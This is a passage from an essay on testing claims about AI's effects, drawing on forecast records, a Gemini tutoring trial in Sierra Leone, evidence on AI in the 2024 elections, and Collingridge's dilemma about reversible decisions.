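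Todd included his own misses. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more than most forecasters on his panel expected, but models passed 40 percent by the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054, but OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026.

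Forecasts of AI progress have not always been too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent and the actual score was 40.7 percent, though the median forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low. Muehlhauser (2016) investigated the opposite complaint, that people had repeatedly overhyped AI. Someone who raises every forecast today because recent ones were too low may be correcting for a mistake that forecasters have already stopped making.

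All of this concerns how large AI's effects will be, not whether they will be good. If growth is twice as fast as expected, benefits of 110 and harms of 100 may become 220 and 200, so the good would still slightly outweigh the harm. But the balance could change if harms grow faster than benefits, for example because schools and election officials have less time to adjust. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. They predicted these economic effects more accurately than they predicted AI's progress.

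### A procedure for new claims

The method for scoring old verdicts can also be used to score a new one. The main difference is that the judge has to write down the test before the result is known.

1. Split the verdict into component claims. Voters told the pollsters in Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, that AI hurts privacy by 63 to 13 percent, but that it hurts the national economy by only 42 to 27. "AI is bad" covers both, and one could prove right without the other.
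2. Name the mechanism. In the scoring sheets, arguments from cheapness have the best record and arguments from a technology's built-in tendency the worst. A claim that AI will spread wisdom because it is open to everyone relies on a built-in tendency, so it deserves less confidence.
3. Ask who controls the technology and what they want from it. If the answer could change, make a separate prediction for each case.
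4. Set a date, a measure and a probability. In 2024, 62 percent of the experts and 33 percent of the public expected AI to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers within 20 years. That is a good claim to test, because officials count truck drivers, but the tester will still have to estimate how many there would have been without AI.
5. Judge the balance separately, and treat the judgment as provisional. Writing down what evidence would reverse it makes it harder to explain that evidence away later.

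The probability in the fourth step should usually be less extreme than feels right. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the computer scientist Carlini (2025) asked people to answer questions about AI with ranges they were 90 percent sure would contain the true answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could have fallen within more than half of them.

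### AI tutors

In 2024, 61 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on K-12 education, compared with 24 percent of the public. AI could help because a chatbot costs very little, while a private tutor costs far more than most families can pay. It could also do harm if students let it do their work and learn less. Researchers can test both possibilities, and in 2026 Google reported a randomized trial.

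In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google's LearnLM team and the organization Fab AI describe a trial with 1,763 junior secondary pupils in Sierra Leone. They assigned 24 mathematics classes to use a tutoring feature in Gemini, Google's chatbot, and 24 to go without. Teachers in the first group were to use it in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, or about 12 hours. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile.

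The result is imprecise because the trial had only 48 classes, and pupils in the same class share a teacher. The reported p-value of 0.029 implies a plausible range of about 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, or from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that a typical pupil there gains only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations in a year. Where pupils normally learn faster, the same gain would equal fewer months. Google also sells the product, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the trial.

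The trial is weaker evidence on whether pupils will let AI do their work. Google reports that in more than 90 percent of conversations, pupils used the tool to understand concepts instead of just asking for answers. But they used it in lessons that a teacher had planned. A pupil alone at home, with homework due the next morning, has more reason to ask for the answer.

The 12 schools were also all in one district, Port Loko (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). Studies of television suggest that children with the fewest chances to learn at home gain most from a new source of learning, so the same tutor might add less where pupils have more books and help.

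The trial also cannot separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of how teachers guided its use. Students who are only given access to a tutor might seldom open it, just as most radio listeners chose music over the lectures.

One trial supports the narrow claim that teacher-led tutoring can raise mathematics scores within eight weeks. The evidence has not settled the broader claim that access to an AI tutor improves learning, or the fear that it weakens students' own skills. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* still refers to the "positive profound effect" that AI can have on learning.

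The most useful next step would be to test the same pupils a year later without the tutor, which most of the calculator trials never did. Even then, the finding may not hold for today's tutors, because companies have replaced their models several times since the Sierra Leone team finished collecting data in December 2025.

### Deception in elections

Before the 2024 elections, many people warned that AI would flood them with convincing lies. In late 2023, 58 percent of American adults told AP-NORC that AI tools would increase the spread of false information in the next year's elections. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years. That same month, thousands of New Hampshire Democrats got a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary.

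Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* reports that 61 percent of the experts and 50 percent of the public expected AI to harm elections. They answered shortly before the November 2024 vote but were predicting the next 20 years, so events in 2024 can't prove them wrong, though those events can be used to check warnings about that year.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections, which Wired magazine had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. Some candidates, for example, used AI to translate or improve their own messages. They judged that the deceptive content in the other half would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that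 year's major elections. Wired's cases are only those that journalists noticed, and Meta had reason to play the problem down, but both sources suggest that AI added little to election misinformation that year.

People who warned about AI fakes argued that they would deceive more people because they had become much easier to make. This kind of argument is usually good, and when it fails, it is usually because supply was not the limiting factor. That was the case here, since lies were already easy to produce and their supply did not limit how many people believed them.

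This is not a clear failure, for two reasons. First, a warning can prevent what it predicts. Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a strong enough argument for a catastrophic risk will probably lead people to avert it, and the same applies to smaller dangers. Regulators made AI voices in automated calls illegal within weeks of the New Hampshire call, and nobody knows how many more such calls there would otherwise have been. Second, small effects on votes are very hard to detect. Economists measured Father Coughlin's two-point effect on Roosevelt's vote eight decades later, and could do so only because radio reception varied from place to place. Fake videos reach every county over the same few platforms, so that method would be hard to use for them.

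Some people also feared that fakes would make voters stop believing anything. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) provides a rough check on that fear. The shares of adults very likely to accept information as factual if it was based in data, or if scientists or an academic institution had verified it, fell by two to four points between 2024 and 2026. Polls of about a thousand people can easily differ that much by chance.

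Chatbots could also give voters wrong answers without anyone meaning to deceive them. McClain and colleagues found that in 2024, 70 percent of the experts and 66 percent of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. By late September 2026, 21 percent of adults had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 12 percent to find out how to vote, AP-NORC reported.

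Suppose chatbots get one in ten questions about voting wrong. If everyone in that 12 percent of adults asked one question, about 1.2 percent of adults would receive bad information. Fewer would be misled, because some would check elsewhere. This harm would come from companies trying to be helpful, while most of the warnings before 2024 concerned forgers. To measure this harm, someone would have to ask the chatbots the same questions before each election and count the wrong answers.

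The table sets out the claims from both examples in the form the procedure requires.

| Claim | Mechanism | Who controls it | Measure | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutors raise test scores | Individual help becomes cheap | Teachers and schools | Test without the tutor a year later | Undecided |
| AI tutors weaken students' own skills | A tool replaces practice | Mostly students | Same test | Undecided |
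| AI fakes deceive voters on a large scale | Forgery becomes cheap | Campaigns, foreign governments, platforms | Share of false election stories made with AI | Not in 2024; undecided since |
| Chatbots misinform people about how to vote | People ask a chatbot and trust the answer | AI companies | Share of wrong answers before each election | Undecided |

These answers are not enough to judge whether AI is good for education or democracy. Anyone judging its effect on education, for example, would also have to weigh how it changes cheating, teachers' workloads and students' reasons for learning.

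### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for better evidence makes a technology harder to control, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses, habits and laws have grown up around it, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". His example was the British royal commission that studied the motor car in the first decade of the twentieth century and thought its most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

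How hard it is to change course on a technology depends on how much else has come to rely on it. Social media fits the second half of the dilemma well. Millions of teenagers had built their friendships around the platforms by the time Australia raised the minimum age for accounts, and most of those under 16 stayed on them afterwards. Calculators are a poor fit, since ministers in England could ban them from a national test decades after they had become common.

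Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct and to keep looking for signs that they were mistaken. The mathematician John von Neumann had reached a similar view in a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes. He thought most first guesses about the effects of new technology were wrong and the only safeguard was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

Being able to reverse a decision can be valuable. Suppose a school thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an AI tutor raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations a year and a 40 percent chance that it lowers them by 0.3. The expected effect each year is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0, so if the school must commit for three years, it should expect no gain. If it learns after one year whether the tutor helps and can drop it if it doesn't, the expected gain is still zero in the first year but 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 standard deviations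 in each of the next two, or 0.24 in total. The school starts with the same forecast either way, so the whole gain comes from being able to drop the tutor.

This suggests acting on a provisional judgment in ways that can be undone and that provide more evidence, such as a trial in some schools, a rule that expires unless lawmakers renew it, or a requirement that companies publish their chatbots' error rates before an election. It also suggests acting sooner when a choice will be hard to reverse, even with less evidence.

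One objection is that caution also does harm. If the Sierra Leone result is right, every year of further trials leaves other pupils without a gain they could have had. That is a good argument for short trials and for spreading a tool quickly where it has already worked, but a weaker one for adopting it where nobody has tested it. The calculation above also assumed that a year is enough to learn a technology's effects, but even a decade may not be enough to learn its effects on children's mental health.

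Another objection is that the public may not trust those who would steer AI. In February 2026, two-thirds of Americans had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly, according to Gottfried and colleagues. A regulator may also keep a temporary rule long after the evidence has turned against it. Laws restricting comic books, for example, stayed in force after the research behind them had lost support. An expiry date helps only if lawmakers let the rule expire.

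The most serious difficulty with relying on correction is that a catastrophe could leave no one to make it. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that would let a small group cause a catastrophe, such as a deadly pandemic. He thinks superhuman AI would greatly speed up their discovery, even if it obeyed its users perfectly. Small corrections can't undo a published recipe, so anyone who takes this danger seriously has a reason to accept limits on AI before the harm can be shown to be real. That reason holds only if the limits lower the risk, and Cowen's doubt that rival countries would cooperate applies to temporary limits as much as to permanent ones.
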